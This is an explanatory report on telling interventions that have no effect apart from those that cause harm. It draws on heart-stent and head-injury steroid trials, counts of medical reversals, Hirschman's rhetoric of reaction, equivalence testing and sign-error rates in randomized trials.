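# Null results and true sign reversals: telling interventions that fail from interventions that harm

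## What separates an intervention that fails from one that does harm?

An intervention is a deliberate attempt to change an outcome, such as a drug, an operation, a school programme or a law. One that people expected to help may change nothing that matters, or it may leave people worse off than they would have been without it. People say that an intervention "doesn't work" in both cases, and some well-known medical statistics also group them together. Giving up either kind of treatment saves money and effort, but giving up a harmful one also spares people an injury. The distinction also matters in AI safety and AI policy, where people must often choose between efforts that nobody can put to a controlled test.

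Two large randomized trials of accepted treatments show the contrast. The COURAGE trial tested stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed coronary artery. American patients underwent more than a million stent procedures in 2004, and most such procedures were elective treatment for stable heart disease, in people who were not having a heart attack. Boden, O'Rourke and colleagues (2007), in *Optimal Medical Therapy with or without PCI for Stable Coronary Disease*, randomly assigned 2,287 patients with stable disease either to the procedure (percutaneous coronary intervention, or PCI) plus intensive drug treatment and lifestyle changes, or to the drugs and lifestyle changes alone. The stents reduced the average narrowing from 82% of the artery's diameter to about 2%. Yet over 4.6 years an estimated 19.0% of the PCI group died or had a heart attack, compared with 18.5% of the other group.

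Boden and colleagues suggest this is because the narrowings that cause chest pain and show up clearly on a scan tend to have thick fibrous caps and seldom rupture, whereas heart attacks often begin at plaques that hardly narrow the artery. In ISCHEMIA, a later trial with 5,179 patients that *Strategies for chronic coronary disease* summarizes, researchers again found no evidence that starting with an invasive strategy reduced deaths or cardiovascular events.

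The CRASH trial tested steroids for head injury, a treatment doctors had used for more than 30 years. A 1997 systematic review had suggested that steroids lowered the risk of death by 1–2%, and the researchers planned to recruit 20,000 patients to confirm or refute that figure. They stopped at 10,008, after the committee monitoring the data showed them the results. *Effect of intravenous corticosteroids on death within 14 days in 10008 adults* (2004) reports that 21.1% of the patients on steroids died within two weeks, compared with 17.9% of those on placebo (1,052 deaths against 893). That is roughly one extra death for every 31 people treated, which the researchers could not explain.

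Both trials overturned the belief that a treatment helped. COURAGE showed that routine early stenting did not protect stable patients from death or heart attack. CRASH showed that, if earlier patients resembled those in the trial, doctors had been killing some of the people they were trying to save.

### Telling an effect from luck

The effect of an intervention is the difference between what happens to people who receive it and what would have happened to them otherwise. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so researchers use a comparison group that gets nothing, a placebo, usual care or a cheaper alternative. In CRASH, the comparison group received a placebo infusion, and the estimated effect was 3.2 percentage points more deaths. In COURAGE, it received drug treatment without an initial stent, and the estimated effect was half a percentage point more deaths and heart attacks.

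Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for luck, but luck can still put more of the sickest patients in one group. The standard error measures how far luck alone would typically move an estimate from the true effect across many repeats of the same trial. For a difference between two percentages, it is √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂], where p is the share of a group that suffers the event and n is the size of the group. This comes to about 0.8 percentage points in CRASH and about 1.6 in COURAGE, though the COURAGE figure is rough because it ignores patients whose follow-up was short. The COURAGE value is twice as large because the trial had less than a quarter of the patients, and the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients. The increase in deaths in CRASH is therefore four standard errors from zero, while the difference in COURAGE is only about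 a third of a standard error from zero.

A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above it. If a trial were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. For CRASH, the interval is roughly 1.6 to 4.8 extra deaths per hundred patients. Medical papers usually report the effect as a ratio, in which 1 means no difference. The risk of death on steroids was 1.18 times the risk on placebo, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.27, entirely on the harmful side of 1. For stents, the hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which events occur over time, was 1.05, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.27, on both sides of 1.

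Researchers use statistical significance to decide when chance is an unconvincing explanation for a difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect, and by convention researchers call a result significant when that probability is below 5%. It was 0.0001 in CRASH and 0.62 in COURAGE. COURAGE therefore gave a null result, meaning that the researchers found no statistically significant effect, which does not by itself establish that there was none. Boden and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a 22% relative reduction in deaths and heart attacks. Their confidence interval excludes any reduction greater than 13%, but it is compatible with a smaller reduction or an increase of up to 27%. A null result is informative if it is precise enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter, and inconclusive if both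 a worthwhile benefit and a serious harm remain possible.

### The verdict and the sign

Calling both trials "reversals" merges two questions, which are whether people should stop using the intervention (the verdict) and whether it pushes the outcome in the opposite direction from the one they expected (the sign).

| | In truth it helps | In truth it does nothing | In truth it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
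| **People expected help** | Verdict and sign both stand | Verdict changes, sign does not reverse (stents, for death and heart attack) | Verdict changes and sign reverses (steroids for head injury) |
| **People expected harm** | Verdict changes and sign reverses | The warning lapses, sign does not reverse | Verdict and sign both stand |

A true effect of zero is enough to change the verdict on an intervention because interventions rarely come without cost or risk. The protection expected from a stent was supposed to justify its price and its risk. Without that protection, routine use is no longer justified, even though the stent has not made heart attacks more common. In a sign reversal, the expected benefit is also absent, and the intervention causes harm. Counts of medical reversals group these two outcomes together, since they include any established practice that randomized trials found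 to be no better than a lesser standard of care.

The grid's columns describe true effects, but trials only estimate them. Steroids almost certainly belong in the right column. Putting stents in the middle column is a judgement that any effect on death and heart attack is probably small, since the interval does not rule out an effect.

### An effect has no sign until someone fixes the comparison

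The sign of a treatment's effect depends on what the treatment is compared with. In COURAGE, patients in the comparison group received the same drugs as the PCI group and could have a stent later if they needed one. During follow-up, 32.6% of them had a procedure to restore blood flow, while 21.1% of the PCI group had a further one. COURAGE therefore compared a stent now with a stent if necessary. It did not test stents against no care at all, or their use in emergencies, where they do reduce deaths and heart attacks.

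Comparing stents with a sham procedure tests a different part of the treatment. Albuquerque and Gomes (2018), in *ORBITA Trial*, describe the first blinded trial to do this, in 230 patients with stable chest pain. After six weeks, the real procedure had not significantly increased exercise time compared with the sham, according to *The First and Final Answer*, a review of the evidence on treating narrowed arteries. Patients in COURAGE knew whether they had received a stent, so expectation may have contributed to the relief they reported. However, ORBITA was small and short, and exercise time is only one measure of benefit.

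The direction of a small estimated effect can also depend on whether researchers count the injuries that come with the treatment. Boden and colleagues counted 35 heart attacks around the time of a procedure in the PCI group and 9 in the other group. With these included, the estimate slightly favors drugs alone. Without them, the rates are 16.2% for stents and 17.9% for drugs alone, which favors stents. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the second estimate doesn't prove that stents help. Counting these heart attacks is the right choice for judging whether patients end up better off, because a heart attack during the procedure harms the patient too.

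Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, reports an argument by the legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes that automatic enrolment in American workplace pensions can reduce total savings, even though it was meant to increase them. They argue that automatic enrolment draws more people into a plan, but if the default contribution is only 3% of pay, some will save less than they would have chosen for themselves.

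Effects also change with time. One year into COURAGE, 66% of the PCI group were free of chest pain, compared with 58% of those on drugs alone. The figures were 72% and 67% at three years, and 74% and 72% at five years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A researcher who measured chest pain only once would therefore report a clear benefit at one year but a null result at five.

A programme with no effect on its target still uses money and staff that could have gone elsewhere, so its overall effect may be negative even if it injures nobody. An intervention with a null result on one outcome may also be beneficial overall. Stents did not prevent deaths in COURAGE, for example, but some patients may reasonably want a year or two of easier exertion. Net harm means that people end up worse off when all important outcomes are counted, so it is a stronger claim than a bad result on one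 measure.

In CRASH, steroids looked null on one of the trial's two primary outcomes but were still harmful. That outcome was death or disability at six months; the other was death within two weeks. *Final results of MRC CRASH, a randomised placebo-controlled trial of intravenous corticosteroid* (Edwards, Arango and colleagues, 2005) reports that 38.1% of the steroid group were dead or severely disabled at six months, against 36.3% of the placebo group. The p-value was 0.079, which is a null result by the usual convention. But 25.7% of the steroid group had died by then, against 22.3% of the placebo group, a difference far too large to put down to chance.

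The steroid group had 173 more deaths but only 100 more people who were dead or severely disabled, so it had 73 fewer severely disabled survivors. We would expect this pattern if steroids killed some patients who would otherwise have lived with a severe disability. A combined outcome counts death and severe disability equally, so it doesn't change when a patient dies instead of surviving with a severe disability. Anyone who thinks death is worse has to conclude that steroids did harm, regardless of the combined figure.

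### Futility and perversity

Political argument has long had its own versions of the null and the reversed sign. The economist Albert Hirschman described them in a 1988 lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, which he developed into his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He was cataloguing the standard objections that opponents raise to social reform. According to the futility thesis, a reform will achieve nothing, because it touches only the surface and leaves the deep structures of society as they were. According to the perversity thesis, it will worsen the very condition that it was meant to cure. (A third objection, jeopardy, holds that a reform will endanger some earlier achievement.)

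In Hirschman's account, critics who make the perversity argument claim that trying to push society in one direction will move it in the opposite one. This is a stronger claim than that the attempt will disappoint or have side effects. His leading case is Edmund Burke, who predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution's promise of equality and rights would end in "an ignoble oligarchy". For the futility thesis, Hirschman draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote about the same revolution in the following century. In Sunstein's summary of Hirschman's reading, Tocqueville implied that the Revolution had changed France much less than people supposed.

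Hirschman thought the two objections were hard to reconcile, since a critic can hardly argue both that a reform will be sharply counterproductive and that it will have no effect. For that reason, he observed, different critics generally make them. The objections also require different accounts of how the reform operates. A reform must have some effect in order to backfire, and according to the futility thesis it has none. Two complaints about the welfare state in his book conflict in this way. One is that benefits create poverty by weakening the incentive to work, and the other is that the money goes to administrators and better-connected groups and never reaches the poor. If the money never reaches the poor, it cannot change their incentive to work.

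The political theorist John Dunn, reviewing the book in 1991, noted that perversity makes "extreme demands on the hearer's capacity to believe", while futility demands very little. But futility is the weaker deterrent. Telling people that an attractive action will have no important consequences gives them much less reason to hold back than telling them its consequences will be bad. Hirschman doubted that perverse effects were anywhere near as common as critics claimed, though he never held that they were always imaginary.

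His point about incompatibility holds only when both claims concern the same outcome. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein make both claims against policies that try to improve individual choices, such as reminders and default settings. In Sunstein's summary, they hold that these policies have modest effects at best on the problems they address, and also that they draw support away from the taxes and regulations that would do more. The futility claim concerns the direct effect on behaviour and the perversity claim concerns the effect on other policies, so they could both be true, but each needs its own evidence. A run of disappointing trials of reminders would support the futility claim but not the perversity claim, which depends on whether voters and officials would have backed stronger measures if nobody had offered them weaker ones. Sunstein, a prominent advocate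 of the policies under attack, accepts that a few of them backfire, but he regards many claims of futility and perversity as speculation without evidence.

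## What do counts of medical reversals count?

The best-known figures on treatments that disappoint come from surveys of medical journals, most of them by the American doctors Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu and their colleagues. They count medical reversals, which are established practices that proved no better than a lesser standard of care. Prasad and Cifu (2011), in *Medical Reversal*, give two famous examples. One is the routine stenting that COURAGE contradicted. The other is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeat that doctors gave to heart attack survivors until the CAST trial showed that the drugs made death more likely. Each counts as one reversal, although the drugs increased deaths and stenting only failed to reduce them.

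### Three surveys and their denominators

For the first survey, a pilot published in 2011, Prasad, Cifu and a colleague read the 212 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2009, of which 124 concerned a medical practice. According to The Incidental Economist's *How much of what doctors do is wrong?*, which reprints much of the paper, 72% of those 124 looked at a new practice, 13% confirmed a current one and another 13%, or 16 articles, reversed one. The reversed practices included steroids for preschool children with viral wheezing and routine statins for patients on dialysis. For 13 of the 16, the reviewers listed confidence in a plausible biological mechanism among the reasons doctors had adopted the practice.

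The 16 reversals make up 13% of the 124 articles, but 46% of the 35 articles that tested an established practice. Retraction Watch's *So how often does medical consensus turn out to be wrong?* (2011) reported one in eight, and compared it with a remark by David Sackett, a pioneer of evidence-based medicine, who had put the share at half. The post has visible corrections, with one wording that treats Sackett's figure as a wild guess and another that suggests he may have been closer than anyone imagined. Ipaktchian (2012), interviewing the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis, described the same survey as 35 trials in which a little less than half of the practices failed to deliver the stated benefit.

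Prasad and a larger team then read ten years of the same journal, from 2001 to 2010. Of 2,044 original articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested an established one. *A decade of reversal* (2013) reports that 146 of the 363 (40.2%) reversed the practice and 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it. The other 79 (22%) did neither. The abstract mentions 139 inconclusive articles, but 60 of them must have concerned new practices.

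The third and largest survey, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019), covered *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017. Prasad and Cifu were among the authors. This time the team kept only randomized trials, and found 3,017 that tested a medical practice. The paper reports the 396 reversals as 13% of that total, but 1,373 of the trials tested novel practices, which by definition cannot be reversals. The reversals make up 24% of the other 1,644 trials.

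Reversals can be counted as a share of all trials, to show how much published research overturns current practice, or as a share of only the trials that test established practices, to show how often those practices fail when tested. Surveys of specialist journals differ in which denominator they use. *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* reports 52 reversals, or 25% of tests of established practices, while *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* reports 64, or 4% of all randomized trials. As a share of tests of established practices, the oncology figure is 13%.

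| Survey | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share of those tests | Share of a wider total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 pilot | 35 | 16 | 46% | 13% of 124 articles on medical practice |
| *A decade of reversal* | 363 | 146 | 40% | 11% of 1,344 articles on medical practice |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% | 13% of 3,017 randomized trials |
| Gastroenterology, 2015–2019 | 212 | 52 | 25% | 1% of 5,898 original articles |
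| Oncology, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% | 4% of 1,542 randomized trials |

The reversal rate also depends on how researchers treat unclear results. In *Evidence Reversal*, a master's thesis that repeated and extended the 2013 survey, Qureshi (2017) found 611 randomized trials of established practices in the *New England Journal* between 2000 and 2016, and classed 54% as reversals. He used only two categories, reversal and reaffirmation. Dropping the 79 unresolved articles from the 2013 survey raises its rate from 40% to 51%, which closes most of the gap between the two rates.

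These percentages cover only practices that somebody thought worth testing, in trials that editors thought worth publishing. Doubtful practices probably attract more trials than secure ones, so the percentages don't estimate how much of medicine is wrong. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* found that reversals of official guidance were infrequent, and points out that the 40% applies only to trials that rigorously test the standard of care. But the same passage describes the 40% as practices found "inferior to a prior standard", although the survey's criterion was only that they were no better.

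### How a trial becomes a reversal

In the study by Herrera-Perez and colleagues, two reviewers independently checked whether each article reported a randomized trial of a medical practice, which could be a drug, a screening test, or even a change in how a hospital organizes care. They then counted the practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if the team could show that doctors used it outside trials, including off-label or outside the United States. When a peer reviewer asked whether this was too permissive, the team conceded in its published reply that the practices might range from "some use to near total use".

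The team then coded each trial's result. A trial was positive if it met its primary endpoint, the outcome its researchers had chosen as the main test. It was negative if it missed that endpoint, or if it measured a hard outcome such as death or quality of life and failed to show statistical superiority over the lesser treatment. Two designs had special rules. A trial meant to show that one treatment was not appreciably worse than another was positive if the result stayed within the agreed margin. A trial comparing two established treatments was positive only if the more expensive one showed a benefit.

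A trial could therefore be coded negative without any evidence of harm. The same code would cover a treatment that killed patients, one that had no effect, and one with a real benefit that the trial was too small to detect.

The team used a third code, "inconclusive", for trials that showed neither clear benefit nor clear harm because their outcomes pointed in different directions, and for trials that stopped early for reasons other than futility or adverse events. Their example is alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for stroke, which by their account prolonged survival without improving patients' ability to function. A statistician might also call a trial inconclusive if its confidence interval included both a large benefit and a large harm, but under this rule such a trial would normally be negative because it would have missed its endpoint.

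These steps produced 415 tentative reversals. The team then searched for systematic reviews, which pool the trials on a question, and dropped 19 cases in which a review contradicted the trial. A review confirmed the reversal in 209 of the remaining 396 cases and was inconclusive in 109. The team found no review for the other 78. So 47% of the 396 reversals had no confirmation from a systematic review.

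In their reply to peer reviewers, the researchers acknowledged that some interventions were harmful "in a statistically significant way" and said they coded those trials as negative because the trials had not met their primary endpoints. A reviewer had asked how large the reversals were, and whether they barely moved the pooled estimates or had decisive effects. The team answered that the work was mainly descriptive, and did not address the size of the effects. The 2019 paper does not divide the 396 reversals into harmful and merely ineffective practices, and neither does the abstract of the 2013 survey. A supplementary file to the 2019 paper summarizes every reversal, so other researchers could attempt that division.

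Without such a breakdown, people have described the same counts in very different terms. 3BL Media's press release for the 2013 survey, *Researchers Identify 146 Contemporary Medical Practices Offering No Net Benefits* (2013), uses the cautious wording. Ioannidis called his accompanying editorial "How Many Contemporary Medical Practices Are Worse Than Doing Nothing or Doing Less?" That question is about harm, and counting practices that were no better cannot answer it. Cifu and Prasad (2015), in *Medical Debates and Medical Reversal*, go further than their own definition when they write that trials show overturned practices to be "inferior" to something less intensive, and sometimes to no intervention.

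### Sorting twenty reversals

The 2019 paper summarizes the main results of 20 of its reversals, which is enough to attempt the missing breakdown on a small scale. The sorting below is this report's own, based on the results in those summaries. A practice goes in the first row if patients did significantly worse on the outcome it was supposed to improve. It goes in the second if that outcome showed no significant difference but the summary reports a significantly worse result on something else, and in the third if neither applies. If a trial compared a practice with both placebo and another treatment, the sorting uses the comparison with placebo.

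| Result | Number | Practices |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly worse on the intended outcome | 3 | Steroid implants for eye inflammation; wearable trackers for weight loss; bypass surgery on a beating heart (first trial) |
| No significant difference on the intended outcome, significantly worse on another | 4 | Immediate delivery after waters break early; compression stockings after stroke; automated chest compression; catheters in the lung artery for heart failure |
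| No significant difference, no significant harm reported | 12 | Vitamin A for newborns; antidepressants in dementia; mammograms from age 40; chemotherapy through the liver artery; the sleeping pill zopiclone; gloves and gowns for all intensive-care contacts; hip protectors; nicotine patches in pregnancy; cervical pessaries; steroid injections in the spine; bypass surgery on a beating heart (second trial); surgery for a torn knee cartilage |
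| No figures in the summary | 1 | Hormone therapy after menopause |

On this count, three of the 20 practices did significantly worse on the outcome most important to the case for using them, and seven did significantly worse on at least one outcome. Applying these shares to all 396 would be a mistake because Herrera-Perez and colleagues chose the 20 to illustrate a range of practices and specialties, not as a random sample. Even in a random sample of 20, three cases would be compatible with a true share between about 3% and 38%.

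Bypass surgery appears twice in the researchers' list because two trials tested it. Surgeons can operate while a machine does the work of the heart, or while the heart is still beating. In one trial of 2,203 patients, the risk of death within five years was 28% higher after beating-heart surgery (interval 3% to 58% higher). In another trial of 4,752 patients, the rate of a combined outcome that included death, stroke and heart attack was almost the same in both groups (hazard ratio 0.98, interval 0.87 to 1.10). The researchers list each trial as a reversal of the same operation, so their total is a count of trials, and the number of distinct practices must be somewhat lower.

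All three practices in the first row did worse than an active alternative. In the weight-loss trial, people who wore trackers lost 3.5 kg over two years, compared with 5.9 kg for those who recorded their own progress on a website. The tracker group would have done better with the website, but they still lost weight. Vision deteriorated in patients with the eye implant, but the comparison group was taking drugs for the same disease, so the trial does not show what would have happened to untreated eyes. Patients who had beating-heart surgery did worse than patients who had a different operation, and were not compared with patients who had no operation.

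The second row contains better candidates for net harm, even though its main results are null. Among stroke patients, 10% of those who wore thigh-length compression stockings developed a clot in a deep vein, against 10.5% of those who did not. But 64 patients with stockings had adverse events, compared with 16 without them, in groups of about 1,260 each. Heart-failure patients who had a catheter in the lung artery spent no more days alive and out of hospital than patients whose doctors relied on clinical assessment alone, but adverse events were nearly twice as common among them (21.9% against 11.5%). In both trials the comparison group went without the extra intervention. Patients who received it had more complications for no detectable gain, which probably left them worse off overall. Someone who looked only at the primary outcome would classify both practices as ineffective rather than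 harmful.

### Promising trials that count as failures

The rule can also be too harsh. "Failed to show statistical superiority" almost certainly means a p-value above 5%, so the count probably includes trials whose results favored the treatment but were too imprecise to be statistically significant. At least three of the 20 fit this description.

None of the following three trials gives good evidence that its treatment does nothing. One assigned 160,921 women to annual mammograms from about age 40 or to usual care. After nearly 11 years, the screened group had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, with an interval from 34% fewer to 4% more. Another trial gave pregnant smokers nicotine or placebo patches, and 9.4% of the nicotine group stopped smoking, compared with 7.6% of the placebo group. The odds of quitting were 26% higher with nicotine, with an interval from 18% lower to 96% higher.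 In the third trial, spinal injections that contained a steroid reduced disability by one point more than injections of anesthetic alone, with an interval from 2.1 points better to 0.1 worse.

The search for systematic reviews offers only a little protection against this error. The review that Herrera-Perez and colleagues quote on nicotine patches found that nicotine replacement raised quitting rates late in pregnancy by about 40% across all the trials. The benefit disappeared when the reviewers excluded potentially biased trials that had no placebo. A reader could reasonably conclude that the patches might help a little and that the question is still open, but the survey counts them as a reversal.

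### Why a null result can be reason enough

The defence of the rule is that its purpose was to find practices to drop, and a practice without a benefit is not worth its cost, even if no one has shown that it does harm. An estimated 465,000 or more Americans a year have surgery for torn knee cartilage. If physical therapy works as well for patients who also have arthritis, many of those operations are hard to justify even when they go smoothly. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also mention bevacizumab, a cancer drug that cost $88,000 per patient per year. American regulators withdrew its approval for advanced breast cancer in 2011, after further research showed that it did not improve overall survival.

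*Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) makes this argument about the gloves and gowns that many hospitals require staff to wear with patients who carry drug-resistant bacteria. Two randomized trials found that these precautions did not reduce the spread of the bacteria, but hospitals kept the rule, and some defenders proposed abandoning it only if someone proved it harmful. Prasad and Ioannidis object that keeping the rule inflates costs and may distract hospitals from alternatives with better early results, such as washing every patient with disinfectant. Harm is also hard to prove because trials measure it poorly, as a peer reviewer of the 2019 survey observed.

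This reply works best for practices that are expensive, risky or burdensome. It is weaker for an inexpensive, safe treatment with a promising but imprecise result, such as a nicotine patch, because keeping it has little downside and dropping it might lose a real benefit. Mammograms are a harder case because their main drawback is medical. The review that Herrera-Perez and colleagues cite puts a woman's chance of benefiting from screening at a tenth of her risk of serious harm from overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have troubled her. If that is right, the verdict against routine screening could be correct even if the 17% reduction in deaths is real.

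Doctors may not drop a practice even when a null result justifies dropping it. Prasad and Ioannidis report that stenting in the United States fell by 13% in the month after COURAGE appeared, but had returned to its earlier level by 2010. They write that supporters of a contradicted practice tend to respond with subgroup analyses, lesser endpoints or further trials with weak comparison groups. Prasad and Ioannidis accept that some subgroup may truly benefit, but they propose that evidence to revive a practice should use outcomes and comparison groups at least as rigorous as those in the trial that contradicted it.

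Prasad and Ioannidis sort candidates for abandonment into three classes. In one class, contradicted practices, the best evidence shows either no efficacy or more harm than benefit, so this class again combines interventions that fail with interventions that harm. Unproven practices are more common. Prasad and Ioannidis cite one study in which the evidence could neither support nor refute 49% of the interventions in a large database of systematic reviews, and another in which 48% of an American cardiology body's recommendations rested on expert opinion alone. They would test unproven practices rather than drop them all at once, and would start with those that have the weakest evidence, the highest total cost, well-documented harms or good alternatives.

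For the last class, novel practices, they recommend restricting use until there is good evidence. Their example is the Wingspan stent, a device for narrowed arteries in the brain. American regulators allowed it onto the market in 2005 because a single uncontrolled study suggested that it widened the artery. The following year, the government's Medicare programme announced that it would pay for the procedure only within a randomized trial. In the trial, published in 2011, 14.7% of the patients who received a stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those given medical treatment alone. Only a few hundred Americans had received the device by then. Medicare's officials could not have known in 2006 that the stent was harmful, but they restricted it because nobody had shown that it helped patients. That decision prevented about nine strokes or deaths for every hundred people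 who would otherwise have had the procedure.

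## When does "no significant effect" mean no effect?

Medicare officials could restrict the Wingspan stent without first deciding whether it was useless or harmful. For many treatments, the only evidence is a trial that found no significant effect, and its p-value cannot show whether the treatment is useless or harmful. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) advises never reading a p-value above 5% as "no effect", and always reporting the confidence interval, the size of the effect and whether that size matters to patients.

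### Reading the interval against a margin

How large an effect must be to matter depends on values and costs, so someone has to choose the smallest benefit or harm that would change the decision. Suppose doctors score patients' daily functioning from 0 to 100 and would ignore any change of less than 2 points. The margins are then −2 and +2. If the whole confidence interval lies between them, the result is an informative null. If the interval extends past both, the result is inconclusive. If it lies entirely beyond one of them, the treatment has an effect that matters.

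Here are four invented trials of established treatments, each of which doctors expected to raise the score.

| Trial | Estimated effect (standard error) | 95% interval | p-value | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 (0.7) | −1.6 to 1.2 | 0.78 | Informative null |
| B | −0.2 (3.0) | −6.1 to 5.7 | 0.95 | Inconclusive |
| C | −4 (0.8) | −5.6 to −2.4 | below 0.001 | Harm that matters |
| D | −3 (1.8) | −6.5 to 0.5 | 0.096 | No worthwhile benefit; harm likely but not established |

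None of the four treatments beat its comparator, so a survey of medical reversals that coded trials as the 2019 one did would put all four in the same category. Trials A and B have the same estimate but support quite different conclusions. Doctors can conclude from A that the treatment changes functioning by less than 2 points in either direction. They learn almost nothing from B, because the treatment might raise the score by 5 points or lower it by 6.

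The equivalence test formalizes the reading of trial A. It consists of two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true effect is −2 or worse and one of the hypothesis that it is +2 or better. If researchers can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they conclude that the effect lies between the margins. In trial A, they can reject both, because the estimate is 1.8 points above the lower margin, or 2.6 standard errors (p = 0.005), and 2.2 points below the upper margin, or 3.1 standard errors (p = 0.001). In trial B, the same distances are only 0.6 and 0.7 of a standard error, so neither hypothesis is close to being rejected.

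An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. In an ordinary significance test, a small, noisy trial will probably end in "no significant effect", so sloppy work favors the conclusion that nothing happened, but such a trial can't establish that conclusion in an equivalence test. A trial can also pass both tests. An estimate of −0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 would show a statistically significant harm that is too small to matter.

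The answer depends heavily on the margin. If doctors cared about a change of 1 point, trial A would no longer be an informative null, because its interval extends past 1 in both directions. Researchers should therefore fix the margin before they see the results, so that they can't choose one that gives the verdict they prefer. The margins for benefit and harm can be different distances from zero. A sensible doctor might want evidence of a large benefit before using an expensive operation, but would stop using it after evidence of a fairly small harm.

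Trial D does not fit the standard readings. The upper end of its interval is 0.5, so it rules out a benefit of 2 points but leaves open anything from a trivial gain to a loss of more than 6 points. Ruling out that benefit is enough reason to stop using a treatment with any real cost. COURAGE, the stent trial, similarly excluded the benefit it was designed to detect but not an equally large harm.

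### How likely is trial D's treatment to be harmful?

A p-value does not give the probability that a treatment is harmful. To calculate that probability, a statistician needs a prior, which states how likely each size of effect was before the trial. The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats every size as equally likely. Treatment D showed no significant difference, but with a flat prior there is a 95% chance that it lowers the score, a 71% chance that it lowers it by more than 2 points, and a 0.3% chance that it raises it by more than 2 points.

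The 95% is probably too high, because a flat prior treats an effect of 50 points as just as plausible beforehand as an effect of 1 point, and real treatments seldom have enormous effects. Gelman (2016), in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, criticizes the common habit of treating a 95% interval that excludes zero as strong evidence about an effect's direction, because this amounts to using a flat prior. Probabilities calculated from a prior are right on average only if the prior matches the effects that researchers study.

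Past trials can provide a better prior. In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) used 23,551 trials from the Cochrane Database, a large collection of systematic reviews of medical treatments, to estimate how often a trial's result points in the same direction as the true effect. The estimate was 91% for p-values between 0.05 and 0.10, where trial D falls, 59% for trial A's p-value, and 52% for trial B's, which is barely better than chance. The uncertainty about direction is harmless in trial A because the effect is too small to matter either way.

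Even a 91% probability of harm may be too high for trial D, because van Zwet and colleagues' method assumes before the trial that benefit and harm are equally likely. Doctors who adopted the treatment presumably had some reason to expect a benefit. If their prior was a bell curve centered on a gain of 2 points, with a standard deviation of 2, the probability of harm after trial D would be about 72%. The weight this expectation deserves depends on how often expected benefits turn out to be real.

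### When a significant result points the wrong way

Noise can hide a harm, and it can also make a harmful treatment look significantly beneficial. Gelman and Tuerlinckx (2000), in *Type S error rates for classical and Bayesian single and multiple comparison*, called a statistically significant estimate in the opposite direction to the true effect a Type S error (S for sign). They defined its rate as a share of the significant results because those results lead researchers to make confident claims. Gelman and Carlin developed the idea further in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014).

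The rate depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the true effect divided by the standard error of its estimate. Call its absolute value SNR. A trial's z-statistic, the estimate divided by the standard error, equals the true ratio plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The result is significant when the z-statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If Φ(x) is the probability that such noise falls below x, then:

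power = Φ(−1.96 − SNR) + 1 − Φ(1.96 − SNR)

sign-error share = Φ(−1.96 − SNR) ÷ power

The first term of the power formula is the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, and the rest is the chance of one in the right direction. At an SNR of 0.84, a significant result with the wrong sign requires noise to shift the estimate at least 2.80 standard errors in the wrong direction, which happens in 0.26% of trials, while one with the right sign requires a shift of at least 1.12 standard errors in the other direction, which happens in 13.1%. So about 2% of the significant results have the wrong sign.

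As the true effect shrinks towards zero, the share of trials that are significant in each direction approaches 2.5%, and the share of significant results with the wrong sign approaches half. Wrong-signed significant results therefore never make up more than 2.5% of all trials, however weak the trials are. The danger is in taking the few significant results from weak trials at face value. Gelman and Carlin thought sign errors became a concern when power was below 10%. At 10% power, the formula gives the wrong sign for about 4.5% of significant results.

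This is hard to apply to a single trial because nobody knows the true effect. A sceptic can assume a tiny effect, calculate a high sign-error share and use it to dismiss any result.

### Estimating the signal in 23,747 trials

One way around this difficulty is to estimate the ratios for a whole population of trials. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected the main result of each of 23,747 randomized trials from the Cochrane Database. If no treatment had any effect, noise alone would give the z-statistics a standard deviation of 1. They spread much more widely than that, and the extra spread must come from true effects or from bias, which the method assumes is absent.

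To separate signal from noise, they described the z-statistics as a mixture of four bell curves centered on zero, then subtracted 1, the variance of the noise, from the variance of each curve. For example, one curve covered 32% of the trials and had a standard deviation of 1.19, or a variance of about 1.42. Subtracting 1 leaves a variance of about 0.42 for the signal, or a standard deviation of 0.64. The approach assumes that small signal-to-noise ratios are more common than large ones.

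The median ratio was 0.84, which corresponds to 13% power. About 88% of the trials had less than 80% power to detect the treatment's true effect. The table below applies the two formulas to the percentiles that van Zwet and colleagues report, assuming in each case that the treatment is harmful.

| Percentile of trials | SNR | Significant harm | Significant benefit | No significant effect | Share of significant results with the wrong sign |
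|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.14 | 3.4% | 1.8% | 94.8% | 34% |
| 25th | 0.37 | 5.6% | 1.0% | 93.4% | 15% |
| 50th | 0.84 | 13.1% | 0.3% | 86.6% | 2% |
| 75th | 1.72 | 40.5% | 0.01% | 59.5% | 0.03% |
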